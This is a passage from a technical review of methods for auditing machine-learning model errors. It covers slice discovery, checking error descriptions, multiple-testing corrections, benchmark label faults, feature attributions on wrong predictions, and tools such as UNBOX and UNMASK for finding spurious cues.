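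Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 of the 60 groups, without knowing which method had produced them. For each group, they looked at 20 images with the misses marked and wrote one description of where the network does badly. Three students described each group, which gave 180 descriptions.

To check a description such as "people feeding a giraffe", the researchers used CLIP to rank images of the object by how well they matched the words. They looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that fitted, without seeing whether the network had recognised them. They compared the network's accuracy on these with its accuracy on the 100 images that best matched the object's name alone. A description counted as correct if accuracy was more than 20 percentage points lower on the images that fitted it. The researchers left out 44 descriptions for which they found fewer than 15 fitting images.

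By this standard, 73% of the descriptions based on Domino's groups were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only Domino was significantly better than random errors.

The share of correct descriptions depends heavily on how they are checked. The researchers tried two alternative methods, and the table gives the shares in per cent.

| Method of checking | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino | All |
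|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main method | 35 | 49 | 73 | 51 |
| Same search, compared with all images of the object | 20 | 41 | 53 | 37 |
| Different search, compared with all images of the object | 48 | 67 | 89 | 68 |

CLIP tends to favour clear views of an object. The network recognised 88% of the 100 best matches for "broccoli" but only 58% of all broccoli images, so the results depend heavily on which set is used for comparison. A different search ranked images by how much better they fitted the description than the object's name. It found more matching images, but they were harder to recognise. Domino came first and random errors last every time, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages.

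The check images also came from the collection that the algorithms searched, so they could include some of the misses that the description was based on. That would make descriptions look more accurate than they are. The samples were also small. With 15 images and an accuracy of 50%, the margin of error is about 25 points, so some individual verdicts are probably wrong.

### Why a clear pattern can mislead

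The students found the algorithms' groups easier to describe than random errors. Their descriptions fitted about 13 of the 20 images on average, compared with 9 for random errors. Researchers have often taken coherence, or a shared visible property, as a sign that a group is a real weakness.

Johnson and colleagues found no significant link between how many images fitted a description and whether the description was correct. Among the 87 checked descriptions of the algorithms' groups, the rank correlation was only 0.06. Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% overall. A study of this size can't rule out a weak link, but a description that fits well still needs to be checked.

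The students often disagreed as well. All three gave equivalent descriptions, such as "broccoli on pizza", for only 25% of the algorithms' groups. They gave three different descriptions for 30%. *HiBug2* (2025) concludes that error slices have no ground truth, partly because people may label the attributes of the same images very differently.

Johnson and colleagues think coherent groups can mislead because the algorithms that find them look for high error. Suppose a network misses the train in 200 of 1,000 photographs, or 20%. Snow appears in 150 of the photographs, and the network misses the train in 30 of those, also 20%. An algorithm that looks for similar images with high error could return 18 of the snowy misses and two snowy photographs in which the network recognised the train. Someone who sees 20 snowy photographs, 90% of them misses, will naturally write "trains in snow". The description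 fits every image in the group, but the network is no worse at recognising trains in snow than trains in general.

A less coherent group can lead to a correct description. Suppose only 12 images in another group show trains from behind, but the network misses 40 of the 80 trains photographed from that angle. Its accuracy on those trains is 50%, 30 points below its average.

The usual definition of the problem allows this. Yu and colleagues require a slice's average loss to exceed the overall average by a set margin, and want the slice to be as coherent as possible. Both conditions apply to the images the algorithm returns, not to all images that fit a person's description of them. Domino, with its usual settings, tends to separate missed images from similar ones the network recognised. CB-SLICE clusters only misclassified images, so its groups have a 100% error rate whatever the images show.

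Konforti and colleagues judge CB-SLICE by how pure its groups are, not by whether each known slice ends up in a single group. Their reason is that a broad slice such as blond men may contain separate problems, for example with young men and with men who have rosy cheeks. That is a good reason to prefer small, pure groups when looking for causes, but purity doesn't measure how well the model does on everyone who fits a group's description.

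### Finding every member of a group

To check "trains in snow", someone needs the error rate on all the snowy trains, including those the network recognised. With text, developers often try to find a group's members by searching for keywords, but a search for "Muslim" misses comments that refer to Muslims in other words. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, built a tool called SemSlicer that has language models do the sorting:

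1. The user supplies a word or phrase, and SemSlicer turns it into a yes-or-no question about a text.
2. A strong language model answers the question for eight sample texts, which serve as worked examples.
3. A smaller, cheaper model answers it for every text in the dataset, whether or not the audited model got that text right.

The researchers tested SemSlicer on 26 groups whose members were already labelled. The best automatic version had an average F1 score of 72%, which rose to 76% after a person improved the questions. (F1 combines the share of selected texts that belong to the group with the share of the group that the tool finds.) Even the automatic version was accurate enough to be useful. The audited classifiers did significantly worse than average on seven of the 26 groups, and using SemSlicer's versions of the groups identified all seven and wrongly flagged one other. Sorting 6,000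 comments cost about $1.70 per group, compared with an estimated $432 for human workers.

Mistakes in sorting usually make a weakness look smaller. If a share p of the selected texts really belongs to the group and the rest are typical of the dataset, then

measured gap ≈ p × true gap

One classifier was right on 93.5% of all comments but only 82.8% of those labelled as being about gay people. On SemSlicer's version of this group, the classifier's accuracy was 87.8%, so the gap shrank from 10.7 points to 5.7. A small measured gap may therefore mean only that the texts were sorted poorly. But some of SemSlicer's apparent mistakes were mistakes in the human labels. The researchers checked 40 texts that SemSlicer seemed to have included wrongly and judged that 24 did belong.

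Seeing all the members of a group can also show that its description is too vague. One researcher asked for texts about gender, got many that merely contained gendered pronouns, and realised they wanted texts about power imbalances.

### Descriptions written by models

*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to name the skill that each benchmark question tests. It arranges these skills in a tree, from broad to narrow, and only then calculates the evaluated model's accuracy on each branch. Because it forms the groups without using the model's errors, it can't create a group by picking out the failures from a larger one.

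EvalTree reports a branch as a weakness only if the model's accuracy is significantly below a chosen threshold on that branch and on every sufficiently large sub-branch. This should prevent it from reporting "algebra" as a weakness when the model does poorly only on abstract algebra. To check the descriptions, the researchers used a language model to pick out all the matching questions in a separate test set. By their measures, EvalTree identified weaknesses more precisely than two older methods, one of which uses a language model to compare samples of failures and successes.

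Zhang and colleagues used Gemini-2.5-Pro to judge whether descriptions from GH-ESD, which also starts from written hypotheses, matched slices defined by experts. They report that 74% did, compared with 36% of HiBug2's tag combinations. Gemini-2.5-Pro had also helped write GH-ESD's descriptions, so its judgements may be biased towards them.

Better evidence comes from applying one description, "bicycle partially occluded by a person", to other images. The team retrained a detector with extra weight on the training images that fitted this description, and its average precision on bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6. Ordinary retraining on all bicycle images raised it to 28.6. This suggests that the weakness was real, although the team didn't test whether giving extra weight to other difficult bicycle images would have helped as much.

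*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (Liu and Yang, November 2026) gives a clearer idea of how many model-written reports are false. Liu and Yang trained eight models to predict stroke patients' outcomes and made 24 copies with one planted flaw each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited all 32 models three times. It could request predictions but not look inside the models, and nobody told it about the planted flaws.

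GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits, but 60% of its 1,089 checkable problem reports failed a check that the researchers had set in advance. Most of the failed reports described something real but small. For 15% of the checkable reports, the researchers couldn't find the problem at all.

The most relevant results are those for groups of patients. GPT-6 Astra reported 55 groups whose predicted risk didn't match what their other characteristics implied, and 34 passed the check. At least 24 of those 34 were planted flaws, so at most about a third of the other reported groups passed.

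The order in which GPT-6 Astra listed problems helped only when there was a large flaw to find. It listed the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 audits that found it. It also reported at least one problem in 21 of the 24 audits of models without a planted flaw. The first problem listed passed the check in six of those 21 audits, and the researchers couldn't find it in 11.

Liu and Yang also showed that a relationship can be in a model without being true of patients. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships it found in the clean models, such as two symptoms that together raise the risk more than expected. Only 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of characteristics. Keeping only relationships that also held in the training data raised the rate to 33%, about the same as for a simple statistical search.

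### Testing many descriptions at once

Even with complete groups, some descriptions will pass by chance if someone tests enough of them. A common test gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the group were no worse than the rest. If an auditor accepts every p-value below 0.05, about 5% of the descriptions that match no real weakness will pass. In a list as long as HiBug2's 3,666 combinations, about 183 would pass even if none were real weaknesses.

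The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. It makes even one false positive unlikely but can miss many real weaknesses. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the p-values of all m descriptions from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which

p_k ≤ (k / m) × q

and accepts the first k descriptions. If the tests are independent, this keeps the expected share of false positives among the accepted descriptions to at most q. Suppose five descriptions have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.045 and 0.20. An uncorrected threshold of 0.05 accepts four, Benjamini–Hochberg with q = 0.05 accepts three, and Bonferroni accepts one.

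Zeng and colleagues don't correct for the number of branches they test, but recommend taking it into account when choosing the accuracy threshold. Zhang and colleagues tried the Benjamini–Hochberg correction on a version of GH-ESD and found its results stayed stable.

Statistical correction can't make up for testing a description on the same errors that suggested it. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) describes a system that tests each hypothesis on its own held-out data and also limits false discoveries. The hypotheses concern improvements to machine-learning models, but the problem is the same. In one experiment, none of five hypotheses was significant. In another, with about 720 held-out examples per hypothesis, the system confirmed all three real improvements and rejected both false ones. A strict test can therefore detect real effects if it has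 enough data.

### When the labels are wrong

Some groups of apparent errors come largely from faulty questions or reference answers. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* reviewed every question that at least one of several leading models got wrong. Such faults caused 77% of the models' apparent errors on SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic problems, and 48% on GSM8K, but only 5% on a set of high-school mathematics questions. In *The Shared Word* (2026), which tests models on Dutch word puzzles, only three of the 532 different answers marked wrong should have counted as correct.

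Labelling mistakes can also form a coherent group. According to *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025), when more than 20% of a dataset's labels are wrong, the likely cause is faulty instructions to the annotators rather than carelessness.

In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 programming tasks that the o3 model had not solved consistently, and found serious faults in 59% of them. In 36%, the tests checked for details that the task didn't require, such as a function name that appeared nowhere in the description. Someone who grouped these failures might conclude that the model leaves out necessary functions. More tasks from the same benchmark would seem to confirm this, because their tests have the same fault. Held-out data therefore can't expose a systematic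 labelling mistake. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

Reviewing only the apparent errors biases the measured accuracy upward, because removing the mislabelled ones can only raise it, while wrong labels that match the model's predictions stay in the data. If reviewers correct the labels of apparent errors in a suspected group but not elsewhere, a real weakness may seem to disappear.

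Once the labels are clean, even a single error can lead to a real pattern. The team that reviewed SVAMP and GSM8K noticed that one model, when asked which of two events happened second, named the first. They generated more questions of the same form, and three models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, got over 85% of them wrong. Those models are now old, but the method of writing down a suspected pattern and testing it on new questions still works.

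### A checking procedure

An auditor who has found a suspicious group of errors can check it as follows:

1. Before looking for groups, set aside test data that neither the audited model nor the slice discovery method has used.
2. Ask two or three people to describe the group independently. Keep every distinct description, and make each one precise enough for a stranger to apply. Decide how large a gap would matter.
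3. Find all the inputs in the test data that fit each description, without looking at the model's answers. If a language model does the sorting, check by hand some of the inputs it selected and some it rejected.
4. Check the labels of right and wrong answers alike, both in the group and in the comparison data. Whoever does this shouldn't know what the model answered.
5. Compare the model's error rate on the group with its rate on other inputs of the same class, and calculate a margin of error. If the model is normally right 85% of the time, about 30 matching inputs give an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point drop at the 0.05 level. A 10-point drop takes about 110.
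6. Correct for every description tested, including the ones that failed.
7. If too few inputs fit a description, collect more before rejecting it. If it passes, the model does have a weakness there, but only changing the described property can show whether that property causes the errors.

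## What do feature attributions show on wrong predictions?

Once an auditor has confirmed that a model does badly on a group of inputs, they can use feature attributions to look for the parts of those inputs that cause the errors. A wrong prediction involves more than one output worth explaining, and the choice of output affects which feature gets the highest score.

### Three quantities to attribute

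Suppose a classifier gives each class c a score s_c, picks the class with the highest score, and converts the scores into probabilities p_c = exp(s_c) / Σₖ exp(sₖ). If it picks the wrong class w when the right one is r, an auditor can attribute:

- The score of the wrong class, s_w. This shows what counted in favour of the model's answer.
- The difference between the two scores, s_w − s_r. This shows what put the wrong answer ahead of the right one.
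- The loss, −log p_r. This shows what made the right answer less probable, whichever class benefited.

A common way to divide any of these among the features is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. Start with every feature hidden, reveal them one at a time, and record how much the quantity v changes when feature j appears. The Shapley value is the average change over all possible orders:

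φⱼ = average over orders of [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

where S is the set of features revealed before j. SHAP is a popular family of methods for computing or estimating these values.

In an invented example, a model misclassifies an image of a saddled cow on a beach as a camel. The table shows how much each feature adds to the class scores, which start at zero, followed by the feature's Shapley value for each quantity.

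| Feature | Camel | Cow | Horse | Wrong-class score | Difference | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four legs | +4 | +4 | +4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Sand | +3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1.6 |
| Saddle | 0 | −2 | +2 | 0 | 2 | 2.6 |

The most important feature is different for each quantity. The legs contribute most to the camel score, but they raise the scores of all three classes equally, so they don't contribute to the error. The sand contributes most to the lead of "camel" over "cow". The saddle lowers the probability of "cow" the most, partly by making "horse" more likely. Without the sand, the model would answer "horse", which is also wrong.

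For diagnosing errors, attributing the wrong-class score is usually less useful than attributing the loss or the difference between the wrong-class and correct-class scores. The difference suits a specific confusion between two classes, and the loss suits a mixed set of errors. When the model has only two classes, the loss depends only on the difference, so the two tend to rank features similarly. Both need the correct label. If the reference label is wrong and the model was right, they will highlight the features that led the model to the right answer.

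*The Statistical Compass* (2026) points out more generally that feature importance depends on the population, the chosen quantity, and how the method fills in hidden features, as well as on the model. Filling them in independently can create combinations that rarely occur, such as a five-year-old with a driving licence, and the attributions then partly describe how the model treats those combinations.

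### Following the loss over time

Loss attributions are easy to average. As *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) explains, a feature's Shapley value for the average loss is the average of its values on individual inputs. If e is the error rate, it follows that

overall mean = e × (mean on errors) + (1 − e) × (mean on right answers)

Suppose a model errs on 5% of inputs, and one feature adds 1.0 to the loss on each error but lowers it by 0.1 on each right answer. The feature's mean effect on the loss is 0.05 − 0.095 = −0.045, so it looks helpful. Averaging separately over errors and right answers reveals the harm, but it doesn't show that the feature is a spurious cue. Errors are the inputs where the evidence pointed the model to the wrong answer, so even a sound feature that points the right way 95% of the time will look harmful on the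 other 5%.

In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) used loss attributions to monitor a model that predicts how long hospital procedures will take. Their data covered 147,000 procedures, with 2,185 features. They trained the model on the first year of data and simulated its use over the next three. Two thirds of the way through the data, they swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 to imitate a software bug. The swap was not noticeable in the model's overall error, but the loss attribution for the "room 6" feature changed abruptly.

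The method also found two problems that the team had not introduced deliberately. The loss attribution for general anaesthesia spiked early in the simulated deployment, and the team traced the spike to a temporary configuration fault in the hospital's record system. The feature for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, lowered the loss at first but gradually began to raise it, because new technology and staffing had changed how long one treatment for the condition took.

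These are good results for a method that needs no list of suspect features. But a hospital using it would have to watch 2,185 curves, some of which would jump by chance. A curve also shows only which feature to investigate, so the team still had to find out what had gone wrong with the anaesthesia records.

### Comparing errors with right answers

In error-stratified attribution, scores can differ between wrong and right predictions for reasons unrelated to the errors. Suppose a bird classifier's attributions for the background average 0.6 on landbirds and 0.2 on waterbirds, whether the prediction is right or wrong. If landbirds make up 80% of the wrong predictions but only half of the right ones, the background averages 0.52 on the wrong predictions and 0.40 on the right ones. An auditor might then conclude that the background caused the errors. The difference disappears when the auditor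 compares wrong and right predictions separately for landbirds and waterbirds.

Difficulty can mislead in the same way. Shapley values for a predicted probability add up to that probability minus a baseline, so if a model is less confident when it is wrong, its attributions will tend to be smaller on errors. Blur and clutter can also change the attributions while making errors more likely. An auditor can reduce these problems by pairing each error with a correct prediction that has similar confidence or is equally hard for other models. But matching on too many characteristics can hide the cause of the errors. If every missed pneumothorax in the chest X-ray example were paired with a detected one that also lacked a tube, the comparison couldn't reveal the tube's role.

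*Explaining News Bias Detection* (Ghosh, 2025) compares two models that label news sentences as biased or unbiased. Across all predictions, the words with the highest SHAP scores were mostly evaluative and emotional in both models. Splitting the predictions by correctness revealed a difference. In the first model, similar kinds of words dominated both the correct "biased" labels and the false alarms. In the second, function words and words about time played a larger part in the false alarms.

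An aggregate explanation would miss this kind of difference, but the evidence for it is weak. According to the paper's appendix, function words and words about time also dominate the first model's false alarms, which contradicts the main comparison. The second model raised only 12 false alarms, and the first raised 37. Ghosh also didn't analyse any missed cases. The published scores imply 111 misses for the first model and 165 for the second, so the analysis leaves out 75% of the first model's errors and 93% of the second's.

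Ghosh's main conclusion is that the first model had stronger internal evidence for its false alarms than for its correct detections. Ghosh bases this on the average size of the word scores, ignoring their sign. But three of the top four words in the false alarms, "said", "tuesday" and "could", counted against the "biased" verdict, so a large average can reflect mixed rather than strong evidence. The second model's scores were smaller on false alarms than on correct detections, which may partly reflect lower confidence.

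*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) used SHAP to explain the predictions of a toxic-comment classifier. When the classifier correctly flagged toxic comments, SHAP gave high scores to insults. On false alarms, SHAP sometimes gave high scores to a single swear word or political term that wasn't abusive in context. The explanations of the correct predictions look reassuring on their own, but the false alarms suggest that the classifier reacts to such words without taking enough account of the rest of the sentence.

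*Cluster Paths* (2025) compares four attribution methods on four photographs from the celebrity dataset CelebA. The heatmaps generally highlighted the hair in the two photographs that the network classified correctly, and eyes, noses and mouths in the two that it got wrong. This could be a real pattern, but four photographs are too few to establish one.

Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, measured how badly generalisations from individual explanations can fail. In one sentence, a sentiment classifier's SHAP score for "memorable" was 0.48. A rule that more positive words score at least this high held for only 3.1% of them. To make it hold 90% of the time, the team had to lower the minimum to −0.01, which left the rule almost uninformative. Even when they derived rules from ten explained sentences, most of the rules held less than 80% of the time. A pattern in a few error heatmaps therefore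 needs checking on other errors and on matched correct predictions.

### Wrong answers from the right evidence

If a model makes a mistake because it attends to the wrong thing, its attributions should fall on the wrong part of the input. In *TRACE*, Morais, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this on five language models that accept audio. They built ten-second scenes from separate recordings, so they knew exactly when each sound occurred, and asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether one sound came before another. They silenced short stretches of the clip and used Shapley values to attribute the gap between the model's "yes" and "no" scores to each stretch. When the model answers wrongly, this is the gap between the scores of the wrong answer and the right one.

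To measure whether the attributions fell on the relevant sound, they calculated

density = (share of attribution on the sound) / (share of the clip it occupies)

A sound that fills 20% of the clip and receives 30% of the attribution has a density of 1.5. The team counted any value above 1 as grounded and found that the attributions were grounded for most errors. The models often responded to the right part of the recording but still made the wrong prediction.

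The sign of an attribution shows whether that part of the clip supported the model's answer, which its location alone can't show. Morais and colleagues set the sign so that a positive value always supports the answer the model gave. If the relevant sound has a positive attribution on a wrong answer, the sound pushed the model towards that answer. Retraining the model to use the right part of the clip would then be unlikely to help.

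However, the threshold of 1 is easy to meet. Most of the scenes had only steady background noise, so a model that reacted to any distinct sound would often pass. The team also compared the relevant sound with the other sounds in the clip, which is a stricter test of whether the model picked out the right one.

### Do people notice a shortcut in a heatmap?

Even an accurate attribution is useful only if someone draws the right conclusion from it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell birds from dogs, using pictures that showed every bird against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network sorted empty backgrounds into sky and bamboo with 97% accuracy, so it had clearly learned to use the background as a shortcut.

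The researchers compared heatmaps from 15 attribution methods with an ideal map that marked only the background. They measured visual similarity with SSIM, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.1. All 15 scored at least 0.78 against a second map, but that map is easier to match because the researchers weighted it by the attributions for the background without an animal.

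They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. The participants saw pictures, predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. With three attribution methods, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a normal model, and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on backgrounds. Most participants said the second model's heatmaps didn't highlight what they expected, but some recommended it anyway. Participants were much firmer in rejecting a model trained on wrong labels, which got medians of 1, 2 and 1, and they overwhelmingly based that decision on its visibly wrong predictions.

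These heatmaps came from pictures that contained the cue. In a real audit, auditors may not know what the cue is or which inputs contain it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested that situation with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a network as relying on the cue only if adding it to images from other classes changed the prediction to the cue's class more than 85% of the time, and as normal only if this happened less than 10% of the time.

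The table gives some of the SSIM scores for the tag. "Gradient" maps show how sensitive the output is to each pixel, and guided backpropagation is a variant that discards negative signals.

| Images | Method | Shortcut network, tag present, compared with a tag-only map | Normal network, tag present, compared with a tag-only map | Shortcut and normal networks compared, tag absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
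| Hands | Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Hands | Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Dogs | Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Dogs | Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.64 |

The methods highlighted the tag when it was present, but they highlighted it almost as much in networks that ignored it. On the dog photographs, the normal network's gradient maps were closer to the tag-only map than the maps from the network that used the shortcut. A bright patch on a suspicious object is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on that object. None of the methods handled the blur reliably.

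The last column is the most relevant to unknown cues because it covers images without the tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that nobody would notice the problem from the heatmaps. But on their scale, scores of about 0.4 mean weak similarity, so the two networks' gradient maps did differ. An auditor usually has only one network, however, and would notice little in its maps without a normal network's maps for comparison.

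In a study that used the same five-point scale, researchers warned only some of the 200 participants that the model might rely on a spurious cue. Without an explanation, both groups gave the shortcut model a median rating of 4. Participants who saw heatmaps gave it a median of 3, whether or not they had been warned. The only median below 3 was a 2, from participants who had been warned and saw results from TCAV, a method that tests how much a concept chosen in advance affects a class. Explanations made people somewhat more doubtful, but didn't lead those who hadn't been warned to reject the model.

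### When the cue is missing

When a model misses cases because they lack a cue, a heatmap of those cases can't highlight the cue, since it has no pixels there. The absent cue's Shapley value is zero because hiding or revealing it changes nothing, regardless of the order in which features are revealed.

A feature's absence can receive an attribution if the input records it. Suppose a hospital model uses a table with a column for chest tubes, a tube adds 2 to the disease score, and 40% of the comparison patients have one. For a patient without a tube, the attribution is 2 × (0 − 0.4) = −0.8. An X-ray has no such column, and a method that hides part of the image behind a grey square can't add a missing tube, so it can't measure how much the tube would have contributed.

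Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, demonstrated the problem with a network that tells sheep from cows. They put a red square in the bottom right corner of the training images of sheep, but not in the test images. The network learned to rely on the square and often misclassified test sheep as cows. They applied Grad-CAM, a standard heatmap method, to one of these misclassified images. The heatmap mostly highlighted the sheep, which might lead someone to think the animal itself had confused the network.

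Their own method looks for the cue in the training data instead. It first scores each training image by comparing two gradients of the loss with respect to the model's parameters, one for the training image and one for the test image:

S = cos(∇L(test), ∇L(train))

As with influence embeddings, a positive score marks a training image as helpful and a negative one marks it as harmful. Bacha and George go a step further and calculate how S changes with each pixel of the training image:

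map = ∂S / ∂(training pixels)

For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with the red square, and the map concentrated on the square. When the researchers put the square in a larger share of the training images, accuracy on sheep fell and the square became more prominent in the maps.

The method explained an ordinary error differently. The network had called another sheep a dog, and the two most harmful training images were a dalmatian that looked rather like the sheep and a picture of a dog and a sheep together. In the second picture, the map highlighted the dog.

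Bacha and George also tested the maps on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. For each of 50 test images, they found the 20 most helpful additional images. They kept only some of the pixels in each helpful image, trained the network on it for one step, and measured the change in loss on the test image. Keeping the 10% of pixels with the highest scores lowered the loss by 0.156 on average, compared with 0.083 for a random 10%. The advantage was still clear at 60%, but not at 70%. This is reasonable evidence that the maps identify useful pixels. It is weaker evidence about errors, because the test used only helpful images and explaining an error often means looking at harmful ones.

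The red square was also an easy case, since anyone scrolling through the training images of sheep would have seen it. The method would be more valuable for a cue that is rare or hard to see, but a person might not recognise such a cue in the map either. The method also requires access to the training data and the model's parameters.

An auditor without that access can still look at inputs that contain the cue. To confirm a suspicion, Adebayo and colleagues advise computing attributions on such inputs for the class that the cue suggests. In the chest X-ray example, the auditor would look at detected pneumothoraces with tubes and at false alarms on other images with tubes. The tube may be prominent in those maps, although it can't appear in the maps of the missed cases.

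### Finding a cue without studying errors

Another option is to generate inputs until the cue appears. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) does this for one class at a time, using only the classifier's output probabilities. A language model writes a short description, an image generator turns it into a picture, and the classifier gives the probability that the picture belongs to the class. The language model then revises the description to raise that probability, for up to 1,000 rounds. Each round takes about 15 seconds on two high-end graphics processors, so a full search takes around four hours per class.

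UNBOX can suggest which cues a network relies on without using its errors or any real images. For a standard ImageNet network, water, waves and sea animals often raised the probability of "snorkel" more than a snorkel did. For another network, straight edges on unrelated objects raised the probability of "horizontal bar".

The researchers were concerned that searching for the best overall description of a class might average out its spurious cues, much as averaging can hide a rare cue in a heatmap. For Waterbirds and CelebA, they therefore had a second model list five details of each generated picture that the classifier confidently assigned to the class, then ranked the details by frequency. On Waterbirds, the ranking gave "branch" for landbirds and "water" for waterbirds.

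They tested the descriptions by using them to sort the training images into groups, including the counter-evidence groups, and then retraining the classifier to do well on its worst group. The table gives accuracy on the worst group in per cent. LADDER is the method described earlier that proposes attributes associated with errors.

| Source of the groups | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 62.6 | 47.7 |
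| UNBOX | 88.6 | 90.0 |
| LADDER | 92.4 | 89.2 |
| True group labels | 89.9 | 90.0 |

UNBOX came close to the result with true labels on Waterbirds and matched it on CelebA. LADDER, which unlike UNBOX uses errors, was better on Waterbirds and slightly worse on CelebA. These figures show that a search based on a class as a whole can find well-known shortcuts without starting from mistakes. They don't show exactly how well each method finds cues, because they compare whole procedures, including retraining.

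These two datasets suit UNBOX because their cues are common and easy to name. Carnemolla and colleagues report that the search did poorly on howler monkeys, which often appear against dense foliage with textures that are hard to describe. The image generator also has its own associations. It will tend to draw ducks on water, so "water" could be a frequent detail even if the classifier ignored the background. Running the same search on a classifier known to ignore backgrounds would help show whether such details come from the classifier or the image generator.

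## How can a suspected cue be shown to cause errors?

Heatmaps and generated images can suggest a cue, but an auditor still has to find out whether the model uses it and whether it leads to mistakes. It helps to separate three claims about a cue and the label k that it suggests:

- The cue correlates with the label in the data, so P(y = k | cue) > P(y = k).
- The model errs more often when the cue is present, so P(h(x) ≠ y | cue) > P(h(x) ≠ y | no cue).
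- The model relies on the cue. If someone removes it from an input and changes nothing else, the model's probability for k falls.

The model in the invented tag example followed the tag every time, but with only ten tagged negatives it erred no more often on tagged images than on others. Conversely, a model may miss more dogs in snow because people photograph those dogs from further away, and then replacing the snow with grass wouldn't help. Even when a model does rely on a cue, that doesn't prove the cue causes errors, since it may mostly lead the model to right answers. To show that a cue causes errors, researchers have to remove it from inputs the model gets wrong and count how many the model then gets right.

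### How UNMASK tests a cue

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate the tests for correlation and reliance in text classifiers. Their main task is natural language inference, in which a model decides whether a premise supports a hypothesis (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). They audited BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models that they had trained on a standard dataset called MNLI. Earlier work had already identified some of the shortcuts these models learn. The procedure has five steps:

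1. GPT-4o reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. This produced 625 candidates.
2. A second model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches its description, and GPT-4o rewrites it if not. Merging near-duplicates left 172 candidates.
3. A statistical test looks for correlations between candidates and labels, with a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Candidates that pass must pass again on held-out examples. The researchers kept the ten best.
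4. Within the counter-evidence group, the procedure measures how often the model predicts the label that the cue suggests, P(ŷ = k | cue, y ≠ k). It compares this with the rate on examples without the cue.
5. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the cue while keeping the correct label. The code checks that the cue has gone, and Qwen3-32B works out the label of the new text without seeing the original one.

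For each accepted rewrite, the researchers calculate

Δp = p(k | rewritten text) − p(k | original text)

They count a cue as used if the average probability falls by more than three percentage points and the fall is significant at the 0.01 level.

The third step measures correlation with an odds ratio:

OR = [P(k | cue) / (1 − P(k | cue))] / [P(k | no cue) / (1 − P(k | no cue))]

The highest value in the experiment was 10, for pairs whose premise contained a word such as "always" or "every" and whose hypothesis contained one such as "never" or "no". Contradiction was the right label for 83% of these pairs, compared with about a third of the others.

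UNMASK is an alternative to methods that start from errors, because GPT-4o proposes cues without being shown any mistakes. UNMASK can therefore find a cue that causes no errors in the available data, which slice discovery can't do. But GPT-4o has to detect the pattern, and someone has to be able to express it as code. Topic and style are mostly harder to express this way than word counts and lengths, so UNMASK misses shortcuts that depend on topic or style.

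### Which cues the edits confirmed

All ten cues passed the counter-evidence comparison on both models, but the edits confirmed only nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The table shows six of the ten cues, and the changes in probability appear to be BERT's, because RoBERTa's were under three points for the cues that only BERT used.

| Cue | Suggested label | Odds ratio | Change (points) | Edited pairs | BERT | RoBERTa |
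|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.5 | −15.0 | 106 | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.3 | −11.1 | 93 | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Negation in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | −7.9 | 421 | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| "Is", "there" or similar in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.4 | −6.8 | 78 | Confirmed | Not confirmed |
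| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradiction | 8.1 | −10.1 | 47 | Confirmed | Not confirmed |
| "Always" or "every" in premise, "never" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | −7.4 | 27 | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

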